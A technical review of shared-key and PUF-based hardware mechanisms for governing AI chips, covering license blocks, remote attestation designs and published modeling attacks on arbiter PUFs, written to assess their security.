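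Petrie's area figure for an AES core is wrong. The paper gives 20 square micrometers on a 40-nanometer process, including protection against side-channel attacks, and concludes that tens of thousands of cores would fit in under 1% of a modern chip. At 40 nanometers, one gate equivalent, the area of a simple two-input gate, is a little under one square micrometer, so Petrie's figure leaves room for only 20 to 30 gates, far too few for an AES core. Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), whose abstract gives no absolute area, only a reduction of at least 55% compared with an earlier protected design.

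Real AES circuits are hundreds of times larger. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues built an unprotected AES-128 core with 2,400 gate equivalents, the smallest reported at the time. Designs protected against basic power measurements need about 6,000 in *Domain Oriented Masking* (2016) and 8,130 in the smallest version in *Guarding the First Order* (2023). AES-256 also has to store a longer key, so 10,000 gate equivalents, or 40,000 transistors, is a reasonable allowance.

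Petrie's conclusion narrowly holds. Ten thousand such blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors, and about 20,000 would use 1%, not counting the antifuses and random-number generators. The AES block would be about a quarter of the size without protection, but it needs protection because it holds a secret, so it saves no space over the signature block.

### The block without cryptography

Petrie's third kind of block holds 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, and the authority has a copy. A physically unclonable function could supply the bits instead. The block's nonce determines 50 random positions, and a valid license consists of the bits at those positions. No computer can work out a bit that the authority hasn't yet revealed, so an attacker has to guess it.

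Each license exposes up to 50 bits to the owner. Petrie assumes monthly licenses, which would come to 60 over five years, but allows for 100 because each restart sets the allowance to zero and requires a new license. One hundred licenses reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. A new nonce would then require about 25 bits that the owner doesn't know, which Petrie converts into 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess per second.

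That figure assumes that the nonce stays the same while the owner guesses. If the block instead picks a new nonce after each failure, the owner has a ½ chance of knowing each requested bit and otherwise guesses it correctly half the time. The chance of getting one bit right is therefore ½ + ¼ = ¾, and the chance of getting all 50 right is (¾)⁵⁰, or about 2⁻²¹. This is higher than 2⁻²⁵ because some nonces happen to select mostly known bits. A nonce with 15 unknown bits is about a thousand times easier to answer correctly than one with 25.

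Petrie's assumption that the owner knows half the bits is too pessimistic, though, because the random positions overlap between licenses. The probability that a given bit is not revealed is 0.995 for one license and 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, for all 100. The owner therefore knows about 39% of the bits, and the chance of success per try falls to about 0.697⁵⁰, or 2⁻²⁶.

| Bits known | Nonce | Difficulty of forging a license | Time at one try per second |
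|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stays the same, with 25 unknown bits | At most 2²⁵ tries | Up to about a year |
| 50% | Changes after each try | 2⁻²¹ chance per try | About 20 days on average |
| 39% | Changes after each try | 2⁻²⁶ chance per try | About two years on average |

A forged license is worth a month of operation. At 20 days per forgery, an owner could keep a block running most of the time, whereas at two years the attack would hardly be worth the trouble. (If each new nonce adds another one-second delay, the last two times double.)

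The owner can attack much faster if the block lets them both discard nonces and keep guessing at the same one. They request new nonces until one requires very few bits they don't know, then try every combination of those bits. With a one-second delay for each nonce and each guess, the best strategy takes about an hour and a half on average if the owner knows half the bits, and about 14 hours if they know 39%. Petrie proposes both delays but doesn't say when a nonce expires, which heavily affects the block's security.

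The simplest remedy is for the block to keep its nonce until it receives a valid license or the chip restarts. An owner who restarted the chip to get easier nonces would also erase the allowance of every block already unlocked, and the chip needs most of its blocks running at once. Security then depends on how hard a typical nonce is to attack. With 39% of the bits known, a typical nonce leaves about 30 bits unknown, and trying every combination would take 34 years.

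Longer secrets also help, but only if the licenses get longer too. Doubling the bits per license to 100 while keeping the total at 10,000 lowers an attacker's chance per try only from 2⁻²⁶ to 2⁻²⁹, because each license also reveals more of the secret. Doubling both lowers it to 2⁻⁵². A one-minute delay would multiply all the attack times by 60 and barely inconvenience an honest owner, who needs only one license a month.

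The authority also has to limit the number of licenses it issues. After 200 licenses, each guess would have about a 2⁻¹⁵ chance of succeeding, and an attacker guessing once per second would succeed in seven hours on average. An owner could therefore use up the secret by reporting frequent power failures.

### Single-use codes and one-time MACs

Much of the weakness in the revealed-bits block comes from requesting the same bits more than once. The authority could instead divide the secret into a numbered list of codes and use each code once. One hundred 50-bit codes would use 5,000 bits, half of Petrie's total, and the chance of guessing the next code would always be 2⁻⁵⁰. Using all 10,000 bits would allow one hundred 100-bit codes.

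Single-use codes need no random-number generator, but the block must keep a reliable count of the codes it has used. If an owner can turn back or freeze the count, one old code will work forever. Antifuses suit this because they are hard to reverse. For the variant that makes nonces from a counter, Petrie calculates that 2,000 antifuse bits would cover daily licenses for five years. But writing to antifuses requires a high voltage supplied from outside the block, and Petrie also warns that an attacker might disable that supply. The block should therefore advance the counter, read it back to confirm that it advanced, and only then grant the allowance, so that the chip stops if the supply fails.

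Another limitation is that a code carries no message. It can't say how much computation it allows or when it expires. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a type of MAC in 1981 that can authenticate such details and is also secure against any computer. For a short message *m*, a simple version is:

tag = *a* × *m* + *b*

The message, the tag and the secrets *a* and *b* are all 64-bit strings, and the arithmetic is in a finite field, a number system in which these strings can be added, multiplied and divided. Suppose the owner has seen the tag *t* for message *m* and wants to forge a tag *t*′ for a different message *m*′. The forgery works only if *a* = (*t*′ − *t*) / (*m*′ − *m*), which is one value out of 2⁶⁴. Seeing *t* doesn't narrow down *a*, because for every possible *a* there is a *b* that produces *t*. The chance of success is therefore 2⁻⁶⁴, however powerful the owner's computer.

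The chip and the authority can keep the same *a*, but each license needs a new *b*, so 100 licenses take 64 + 6,400 = 6,464 secret bits. If the authority issues two different licenses with the same *b*, the owner can subtract one tag from the other and solve for *a*. Knowing *a*, the owner can work out *b* from any genuine license and change the amount. The authority must therefore keep its own count and not rely on the number the owner reports.

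| Method | Secret bits per block for 100 licenses | Chance that one guess works | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256 | 256 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | AES and random nonces |
| Revealed bits | 10,000 | 2⁻²⁶ after 100 licenses, with a new nonce each time | Random nonces |
| Single-use codes | 5,000 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | A reliable counter |
| Wegman-Carter MAC | 6,464 | 2⁻⁶⁴ | A reliable counter |

Unlike the AES key, the other secrets run out after 100 licenses, and they take up much more storage. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had its own 10,000 bits, the authority would have to store 12.5 megabytes per chip, or 12.5 terabytes for a million chips. AES keys for the same blocks would take 320 gigabytes, or almost nothing if the authority derived them from a master key. Deriving the longer secrets the same way would defeat their purpose, because they would depend on cryptography again. GMAC, described in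 the previous section, involves a similar tradeoff, since it is a Wegman-Carter MAC that uses AES to generate each *b*.

These methods are therefore worth using in a small share of the blocks, in case AES fails. They don't protect against an owner who can read the antifuses, because the secret is physically on the chip even if no computer can calculate it.

### DARPA's keyed dielets

The US military's research agency, DARPA, had already tried to authenticate chips with a tiny circuit and a remote server, because it worried about counterfeit and recycled parts in military equipment. In 2014 it asked for proposals under its Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) program. DARPA (2014) called for a "dielet", a piece of silicon 100 micrometers square with a full encryption engine and tamper sensors, that a manufacturer could attach to an ordinary component. DARPA (2015)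 envisaged dielets with up to 100,000 transistors that would cost less than a cent each.

To check a part, an inspector holds a radio probe near it. The probe powers the dielet and sends it a cryptographic challenge, and a remote server verifies the answer. This suggests a shared key, although the program's public descriptions mention only encryption. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* calls for a dielet too fragile to remove intact, since a counterfeiter could otherwise move it to another chip.

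The program produced working hardware. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”* reports that a team led by Northrop Grumman made its dielet on a 14-nanometer process. Another contractor, SRI International (2018), presented a complete system with a reader and a verification server. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) still described prototypes. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, later reported that SHIELD was in its final stages and that a new DARPA program, AISS, would build on it. DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any large-scale use since.

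SHIELD is good evidence that a keyed circuit can be small and cheap. It is weaker evidence that such a circuit would work for chip governance, because a dielet only identifies the package it sits in. It doesn't measure a GPU's firmware or stop the GPU from running, and someone has to bring a probe to the dielet to read it. A regulator might use one during a physical inspection, but not to check remotely on a chip in another country.

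### Other proposals

There are very few other shared-key proposals for governing AI chips. The most developed is *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis. Its design uses a stored key and a replay counter to authenticate a message that disables or slows a GPU. Forzani implemented the circuit for two small GPU designs and estimated that it would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Unlike Petrie's blocks, which stop if nothing arrives, the GPU runs until it receives the message, so an owner who can block the message can keep using the GPU.

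Some work outside governance also makes hardware depend on a secret. In *LLA* (2025), a key inside an AI accelerator unlocks a scrambled model, so a stolen copy is useless on other hardware. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) derives a chip's activation key from a physically unclonable function. Neither design includes an authority that renews permission, but a designer could adapt parts of both.

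The better-known governance proposals rely on public keys. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes that firmware on existing chips check signed licenses. It also suggests counting used licenses in spare fuse memory, which might have room for only tens or hundreds of bits. The same limit would apply to single-use codes on existing chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips use private keys to sign measurements of their use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor to monitor each AI chip. This processor would use public-key cryptography, ideally a quantum-resistant kind, to verify updates and sign certificates.

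In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveys 20 governance mechanisms and calls Petrie's off-switch the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. But the survey describes only the elliptic-curve block, and it classifies off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Nobody appears to have published a full specification of the AES block or the revealed-bits block, or to have built either into an AI chip.

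## Remote attestation without public-key hardware

Shared-key attestation has progressed much further on small, cheap devices than on AI chips. Electricity meters and medical implants often run on microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers with a slow processor and a few kilobytes of memory. Their designers may leave out public-key cryptography to save money and power, but the devices can still compute a hash or a MAC. A remote verifier can't rely on a hash alone, because malware can send the hash of the approved program while running a different one. A MAC is stronger evidence, but only if malware on the device can't use the key, so most of the design work goes into keeping the key away from every program except the one that measures the device's software.

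### A key that only one program can read

El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012), in *SMART*, showed how to do this with small changes to an ordinary microcontroller. They put the attestation program in read-only memory (ROM), where no software can alter it, and stored the key where only that program can read it. A check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and the start and end addresses of the memory it wants to check.
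2. Ordinary software on the device calls the ROM program, which turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another.
3. The ROM program computes an HMAC tag over the request and every byte of the chosen memory.
4. It writes the tag to ordinary memory and erases its own working data. If the verifier has asked for this, it then jumps straight into the code it has just measured.
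5. The verifier, which has the same key and a copy of the approved software, computes the tag it expects and compares the two.

The hardware enforces the rules by monitoring the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. The chip resets if any code tries to read the key while the program counter is outside the ROM program. It also resets if the processor enters the ROM program anywhere but the first instruction or leaves it anywhere but the last. Otherwise malware could jump into the middle and use fragments of the trusted code to leak the key. Every reset wipes the memory, in case an unfinished calculation left traces of the key.

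The measurement must also run without interruption. Otherwise, malware could pause it and escape detection by copying itself from memory that the program hadn't yet measured into memory already measured.

El Defrawy and colleagues changed fewer than 200 lines of hardware code in each of two microcontrollers. The chips grew by about 10%, mostly because of the added ROM. Measuring one kilobyte took 287 milliseconds at 8 MHz. The researchers chose a shared key to keep the hardware minimal and noted that public keys could make key management easier.

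### What formal verification added

The security argument for SMART was informal and had a gap. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, found that SMART assumed interrupts turn off instantly. An interrupt that arrived after the command to turn them off, but before it took effect, could expose the key. Their design, VRASED, resets the chip if an interrupt occurs while the attestation program is running. It also guards against direct memory access, which lets other hardware read memory without going through the processor. SMART assumed that direct memory access was switched off.

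VRASED expresses each hardware rule as a logical statement that must hold at every moment. The rule protecting the key is:

(program counter outside attestation code) AND (processor is reading) AND (address is in key memory) → reset

A program called a model checker examined every state that the added circuit can reach and confirmed, in 0.28 seconds on a desktop computer, that the circuit obeys all the rules. The HMAC code came from a library that other researchers had already verified. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues then proved that the rules and the HMAC code together prevent even an attacker who controls all the other software from producing a valid tag for memory contents that the device didn't hold, except with negligible probability.

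The proof assumes that the rest of the processor works as specified, that the compiler translates the code correctly, that HMAC is secure, and that nobody attacks the hardware physically. On a test version of the microcontroller, VRASED needed 6.6% more logic elements and 5.4% more registers, plus 4.5 kilobytes of ROM and 2.3 kilobytes of reserved working memory. Measuring four kilobytes took 3.6 million processor cycles (0.45 seconds at 8 MHz), compared with about 9 million cycles for one elliptic-curve key exchange on the same kind of processor.

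Later work used VRASED for more than checking memory. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) extends it to prove that a program ran. In *CASU* (2022), the device computes a tag over new software and compares it with a token in the update request before installing the software. A governed chip could check its firmware updates this way instead of using signatures, but anyone who extracted the chip's key could then also forge updates for that chip.

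### Secrets that depend on the software

SMART and VRASED measure memory when the verifier asks. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, measures software as the device starts up. Each layer of software receives a secret computed from the previous layer's secret and a measurement of the new layer, so changing a layer's code also changes its secret.

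The Trusted Computing Group's *Symmetric Identity Based Device Attestation* (2020) applies this approach to shared keys. With HMAC as the derivation function, a chain for a device that loads a bootloader, then firmware, then a program that monitors usage could look like this:

*S*₁ = HMAC(*S*₀, hash of bootloader)

*S*₂ = HMAC(*S*₁, hash of firmware)

*S*₃ = HMAC(*S*₂, hash of usage monitor)

The hardware holds the device secret *S*₀ and blocks access to it before the bootloader starts. The bootloader gets *S*₁, uses it to compute *S*₂ for the firmware, and erases *S*₁ before handing over control. The firmware does the same with *S*₂, computing *S*₃ for the usage monitor, which uses it to compute a MAC over the verifier's nonce.

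Small numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose that, instead of HMAC, each step multiplies the secret by the hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. (This would be useless in practice, because anyone could reverse it.) The device secret is 37, and an update changes the firmware's hash from 45 to 46:

| Program | Hash before | Secret before | Hash after | Secret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
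| Bootloader | 12 | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| Firmware | 45 | 83 | 46 | 22 |
| Usage monitor | 8 | 58 | 8 | 75 |

The usage monitor's secret has changed because the firmware beneath it is different, even though the monitor itself is the same. A verifier that expects 58 will reject the device's answer. If the update was legitimate, the verifier recalculates with the new hash and gets 75.

The example also shows why each layer has to erase its secret. If the altered firmware could read the bootloader's secret, 40, it could multiply that by the approved hash, 45, and get 83, the approved firmware's secret.

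A failed check doesn't show which layer changed, but the device can send the hashes it claims to have measured, and the verifier can recompute the chain from them. False hashes would produce the wrong secret. The verifier may not need *S*₀, because a manufacturer could give a regulator only the *S*₃ for an approved combination of software. The regulator could then check, or fake, answers from a chip running that combination, but it couldn't derive *S*₀ or the secret for other firmware. The manufacturer would have to supply a new secret for each chip after every update.

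The main weakness is that the chain describes only what the device loaded at startup. A successful exploit leads to different keys, as the Trusted Computing Group says, but only once the device restarts and measures the altered code. Until then, an attacker who takes over the running usage monitor can keep using *S*₃. El Defrawy and colleagues made the same objection to startup measurements in general, and it was one of their reasons for measuring on request.

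### Devices that are often offline

A verifier can't send a nonce to a device it can't reach. And if it makes contact only occasionally, malware can do its work and delete itself between checks. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, had the device measure itself on a schedule instead. At time *t* it stores:

*t*, hash of memory, MAC(*K*, *t* ‖ hash of memory)

The verifier collects these records later. The device can keep them in unprotected memory, because malware can delete or alter a record but can't forge one without the key. The verifier can treat a missing record as a warning. Collection is fast because it requires no cryptography on the device. On a 1 GHz test board, it took 0.015 milliseconds, whereas a new measurement of 10 megabytes took 286 milliseconds.

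The records take little storage. If each record has an 8-byte time, a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte MAC, a 31-day month of hourly records takes about 54 kilobytes. The device overwrites the oldest records first, so the verifier has to collect them before that happens.

With a fixed schedule, malware could leave just before each measurement. Carpent and colleagues suggest choosing the intervals with a random-number generator seeded with the secret key. If the device measured itself at one unpredictable moment each hour, malware present for 15 minutes of an hour would have a 25% chance of being caught. Over ten such visits, the chance would rise to about 94%.

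The clock replaces the nonce, so software must not be able to change it. Otherwise malware could delete the record that exposed it, turn back the clock, and let the device make a clean record for the same period after the malware had left. The prototype's clock counts processor cycles, which is enough against malware but perhaps not against an owner who can slow the chip's clock signal. Missing records would also be harder to interpret if the owner could claim a power cut. Carpent and colleagues face a similar problem with devices that may abort a measurement to do urgent work, and conclude that the verifier needs an outside policy for judging excuses.

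### When the small device asks the questions

Sometimes the device that needs the attestation is the simpler one. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an electronic key tag that should check a phone's software before copying a door key to it. The tag can't do public-key cryptography and can communicate only with the phone, but it shares a secret key with an online verifier.

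The tag encrypts a nonce and the phone's identity with the key it shares with the verifier, using a method that also detects tampering, and gives the result to the phone, which can't read it. The phone adds measurements of its own software, signs everything, and sends it to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature, identity and measurements, then encrypts its verdict and the original nonce with the same key. The phone passes this to the tag, which checks that the nonce and identity match.

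The tag's part of the protocol took 6 kilobytes of code and added about 200 milliseconds, nearly all from the extra exchange of messages. An automated search found no attack by someone who controls the network but can't compromise the verifier or the phone's secure hardware.

Like the tag, a licensing circuit inside a GPU depends on another device, the owner's server, to carry messages to and from the authority. If the authority required evidence about that server before renewing a license, this protocol would let the circuit check the verdict with only a shared key. But the server, like the phone, would still sign its evidence. An attacker who could forge that signature could get a genuine favorable verdict, so a design that avoids public-key mathematics altogether would also need a shared key for the server's evidence.

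*Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani, 2026) describes a design for electricity meters that uses shared keys throughout attestation. It hashes items such as the meter's identity, settings and software version, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. The meter sends HMAC(*K*, root ‖ nonce), and the server compares this with the value it computes from its own copy of the root and key. Each meter has its own key, which its secure hardware doesn't release to ordinary software.

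The items Shakiba and colleagues list are stored data, such as a version number, which can stay the same while the code changes. A designer who wanted to attest software should therefore include a hash of the code itself. The speed on a real meter is also uncertain, because they simulated the meter on a laptop. With 1,024 items, an attestation took 27 seconds, including about 21 seconds exchanging data with secure storage.

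The tree could be more useful for an AI chip than for a meter. A chip could reveal one item, such as its firmware hash, without revealing its usage records. In a tree of 1,024 items, the verifier would need only ten other hashes, or 320 bytes, to recompute the root. The chip should add random data to each private item before hashing it, because otherwise the verifier could guess a simple value and check it against the hash.

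### A MAC inside the machine and a signature outside

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) use both shared-secret and public-key cryptography. SGX runs sensitive programs in enclaves, protected areas of memory that the operating system can't read. To prove its identity to another enclave on the same processor, an enclave requests a report from the processor. The processor includes a hash of the enclave's initial code in the report and computes a CMAC tag with a key that only the processor and the receiving enclave can obtain. The receiving enclave requests the key, recomputes the tag and checks that the two tags match.

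Local attestation between Intel enclaves avoids the usual problem of giving the verifier a copy of the secret, because both parties are on the same chip. A remote verifier has no access to that secret, so a special Intel enclave checks the local report and then signs it with a private key. The verifier checks the signature using Intel's certificates.

Intel first used a group signature that hid which processor had signed, and later added ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. The local MAC worked with both. A chip designer could likewise use MACs between the parts of an AI accelerator, so that only the outer signature would need replacing if elliptic curves fail. Until it was replaced, though, a forger who had the private key wouldn't need a valid local report.

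### What carries over to an AI accelerator

Saving chip area or computation is not a good reason to leave public-key cryptography out of an AI accelerator. Petrie's elliptic-curve circuit would take up only a tiny part of the chip. Even some microcontrollers can handle signatures. In *LIRA-V* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan, 2021), two small devices use elliptic-curve signatures to attest to each other. This takes 11 seconds when each device measures 64 kilobytes of its memory and 31 seconds when each measures 256 kilobytes. The trend suggests that everything except the measuring, including the signatures, takes only about four seconds.

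The reason to use shared keys in an accelerator is therefore distrust of public-key mathematics. Most of the measurement methods work with either shared-key or public-key cryptography. For example, Carpent and colleagues say that replacing the MACs in ERASMUS with signatures would add overhead but have no real effect on security.

Measuring all of an accelerator's memory, as SMART might on a microcontroller, would make little sense. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so hashing it at one gigabyte per second would stop the chip's work for 80 seconds. The verifier also couldn't know what hash to expect, because the memory holds models and intermediate results that keep changing. It would be more practical to measure the firmware of the chip's security processor, both at startup with a DICE chain and at intervals while it runs. A separate security processor could also store the key where the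 main processor can't read it, so SMART's checks on the main processor's program counter wouldn't be needed.

SMART, VRASED and LIRA-V all exclude physical attacks, and this assumption is the hardest to carry over to AI chips. El Defrawy and colleagues considered such attacks improbable in many places with restricted access, such as factories and utility stations. With a smuggled GPU, however, the person who controls access to the building may be the attacker. VRASED's proof would still be valid, but it would not cover an owner who read the key with laboratory equipment.

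*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024) reviews 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices, at least 18 of which don't consider a physical attacker. Those that do often rely on invasive attacks taking time. Some have devices send regular signals and treat a device as compromised if it stays silent for too long. Others keep changing a secret, so that a device that misses an update can no longer attest.

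A regulator could use either method for AI chips, since an owner would probably have to take a GPU out of service to open it. But chips also stop responding when they are in transit, in storage or broken. The regulator would need a way to readmit them, perhaps after a physical inspection, and a smuggler would want to make a chip that had been opened in a laboratory look like one that had been in storage.

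## Physically unclonable functions as a source of chip secrets

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between transistors of the same design. The chip regenerates its secret from that output each time it starts, and the secret disappears when the power goes off. A key stored in fuses, by contrast, stays in the chip when the power is off, so an owner with a laboratory can search for it for as long as they like. Nobody chooses the PUF's secret, and in principle even the manufacturer cannot build a second chip that produces the same one.

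In most products, a PUF only supplies or protects a secret, and the chip still needs a MAC or a signature to authenticate itself with that secret. For instance, Analog Devices sells two small authentication chips that protect their keys with the same kind of PUF. The DS28E50 uses its key for a MAC built on the hash function SHA-3, while the DS28E38 uses its key to make elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone who could compute elliptic-curve private keys from public ones could forge the DS28E38's signatures without attacking its PUF.

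In a larger design, described in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026) used a PUF to supply the device secret at the start of a DICE chain. Using the PUF added less than 1% to the startup time. A DICE chain can also end in a public-key pair, and if that pair uses elliptic curves, its signatures are no safer than the DS28E38's.

### A key from memory cells

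Researchers classify PUFs as "weak" or "strong" by the number of inputs they accept, not by their security. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) defines a weak PUF as one with very few possible inputs, or only one, whose output the chip never reveals. A strong PUF can be queried by anyone and has so many possible inputs that nobody could record all the outputs in days or weeks.

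The best-known weak PUF is ordinary static memory (SRAM), which most processors already contain. Each memory cell has two inverters connected in a loop that can settle at either 0 or 1. When the power comes on, the slightly stronger inverter usually determines which. Most cells therefore start in the same state every time, and a few thousand of them form a pattern unique to the chip. But in some cells the inverters are so evenly matched that a change in temperature or voltage can change the starting state. If 5% of the cells differ from one startup to the next, the raw pattern is useless as a key, because a single wrong bit produces a completely different MAC.

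The chip corrects these errors with helper data, which it creates once, at enrolment. Suppose it has to reproduce a random bit, 1, using seven cells that start as 0110100. It writes the bit seven times, as 1111111, and combines the two strings by exclusive-or to get the helper data, 1001011, which it can keep in unprotected memory. At a later startup, one cell flips and the seven cells read 0110110. Combining them with the helper data gives 1111101, and a majority vote recovers the 1.

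The vote fails only if at least four of the seven cells are wrong. With 5% noise, this happens to about 0.02% of the bits. All 256 bits of a key must be correct, so the chip would get the wrong key at about 5% of startups. Designers therefore add a second code. With 27 extra check bits, a standard code can correct any three errors among the resulting 283 bits, which reduces failures to about one startup in three million. The key then uses 283 × 7 = 1,981 memory cells, or about 250 bytes. The chip hashes the recovered bits to get the key. Cryptographers call this kind of procedure a fuzzy extractor.

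An attacker who reads the helper data 1001011 learns that the cells started as either 0110100 or the exact opposite. If each cell is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, the attacker learns nothing about the hidden bit. But if 60% of the cells start at 1, an attacker who always guesses the pattern with more 1s will get 71% of the bits right. The 256-bit key then offers only about 120 bits of protection, which is still far too many to search but less than half of what the NSA's suite calls for. Manufacturers have to measure this bias across many chips and use more cells, or a different code, to make up for it. The chip should also check that nobody has altered the helper data, because an attacker who changes it and sees whether the chip still works can learn about the key.

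### How the verifier gets the secret

In Sisinni and colleagues' design, the device generates a secret that even the manufacturer doesn't know. This works well with signatures, since the chip only has to export a public key. With a shared key, somebody must read the secret out of the chip at least once, normally at the factory. The manufacturer could keep a copy, and the verifier must again protect a database of secrets. Key diversification can't replace that database, because no master key can reproduce a secret that came from random variation in silicon.

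Alternatively, the factory can load a diversified key into the chip, which encrypts it under its own PUF secret and stores only the encrypted version. The verifier then needs no database, but a stolen master key exposes every chip despite the PUF.

In a shared-key scheme, a PUF improves security only on the chip's side. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, prefers PUFs to fuses because attackers can image fuses and read their contents. With a PUF, an attacker generally has to attack the chip while it is running or measure the PUF itself.

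### Strong PUFs and the arbiter

Strong PUFs are meant to make the MAC unnecessary as well. The standard example is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals start together and race through a row of stages, typically 64. Each bit of the challenge controls one stage, setting whether the signals go straight through or swap paths. At the end, a circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. Sixty-four stages allow 2⁶⁴ challenges, and each chip responds to them differently because the delays in wires and transistors vary slightly from chip to chip.

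At the factory, the verifier sends the chip random challenges and records the challenge-response pairs. Later, it resends some of the challenges and compares the new answers with the recorded ones, allowing for noise in the chip's answers. If it sends 128 challenges and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a genuine chip will get six or seven wrong on average. A verifier that tolerates up to 20 errors would reject a genuine chip only once or twice in a million checks, while someone guessing at random would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

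To prevent replays, the verifier must use each pair only once. A daily check over five years would use about 234,000 pairs per chip. For a million chips, the answers alone would take up 29 gigabytes, while a million 256-bit keys would take up 32 megabytes. The verifier also has to keep the unused pairs secret, since a thief could use them to impersonate the chips. It could save space by storing a mathematical model of each PUF instead. *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* (Ferens, Dushku and Kosta, 2025) describes this as a legitimate use of modeling. But anyone who stole the model could answer any challenge, just as if they had stolen a key.

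### Why a computer can learn an arbiter

An accurate model is possible because the arbiter is so simple. Let *w*ᵢ be the lead that the first signal gains in stage *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be +1 if the stage is straight and −1 if it swaps the signals. Each swap reverses any lead built up so far, so the final lead is:

Δ = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where *x*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *c*ₙ

The answer depends only on whether Δ is positive or negative. For example, three stages might have leads of 5, −2 and 1 picoseconds. If all the stages are straight, Δ = 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. If only the second stage swaps the signals, *x*₁ and *x*₂ become −1, so Δ = −5 + 2 + 1 = −2 and the answer changes.

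An attacker doesn't know the leads, but can compute every *x* from the challenge. Each recorded pair narrows the range of possible leads, and with enough pairs a standard statistical method can estimate them all. Rührmair and colleagues needed 18,050 pairs to model a simulated 64-stage arbiter with 99.9% accuracy, which took 0.6 seconds on a computer worth less than €1,000. Doubling the number of stages only about doubled the number of pairs needed.

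An attacker's model only has to make no more mistakes than the verifier tolerates, so it can succeed with less than 99.9% accuracy. *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports 90% accuracy from 500 challenge-response pairs measured on real chips. A model that accurate would pass the 128-challenge check above about 98% of the time, and an eavesdropper could collect the 500 pairs from four checks.

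### Attempts to make strong PUFs harder to learn

The obvious fix is to give several arbiters the same challenge and output the exclusive-or (XOR) of their answers, so that an attacker sees only the combined bit. Researchers proposed this design, the XOR arbiter PUF, in 2007, and Rührmair and colleagues needed 31 hours of computing to model one with six arbiters. Adding arbiters makes the PUF harder to model but also makes its output noisier. If each arbiter is wrong 5% of the time, the combined bit is wrong 23% of the time with six arbiters and 41% with sixteen.

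The noise helps attackers too. In 2015 Georg Becker sent the same challenges repeatedly and recorded which answers changed. An unstable answer means the race in at least one arbiter was nearly a tie, which gave him enough information to model the arbiters one at a time. Designers could respond by making the arbiters more reliable or by blocking repeated challenges. Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack*, avoided both defenses by sending slightly different challenges and seeing which changes flipped the answer. Their attack works even on a PUF with no noise.

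*The Interpose PUF* (2019) reported that no existing silicon design was at once lightweight, stable and backed by a rigorous security argument, and proposed a new one. The new design feeds the output of one XOR arbiter PUF into the middle of another's challenge, so the attacker doesn't know one of the second PUF's input bits. *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) showed how to model the two parts separately, which makes the design about as hard to learn as the larger of its two parts alone.

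| Simulated design, 64 stages | Pairs needed | Accuracy of model | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | 640 | 95% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR of 6 arbiters | 200,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Interpose PUF, 8 + 8 arbiters | Up to 300 million | Over 95% | Wisiol and colleagues |
| XOR of 10 arbiters, no noise | 3.4 million | 93% | Sayadi and colleagues |
| Interpose PUF, 1 + 10 arbiters, no noise | 13.6 million | 91% | Sayadi and colleagues |

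*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* points out that the accuracy figures mean little without the number of challenge-response pairs. Someone who could only listen to a daily check could not collect three hundred million pairs. But anyone holding the chip could collect them in five minutes if its PUF answered a million challenges per second, and in chip governance the suspect is usually the owner.

Sayadi and colleagues also report about 94% accuracy against a PUF with 16 arbiters, but that figure is for each arbiter separately. If the errors were independent, a model of the combined output would be right only about 57% of the time and would fail the 128-challenge check. The attacker could probably improve the model with further training, so its low accuracy gives a designer little assurance.

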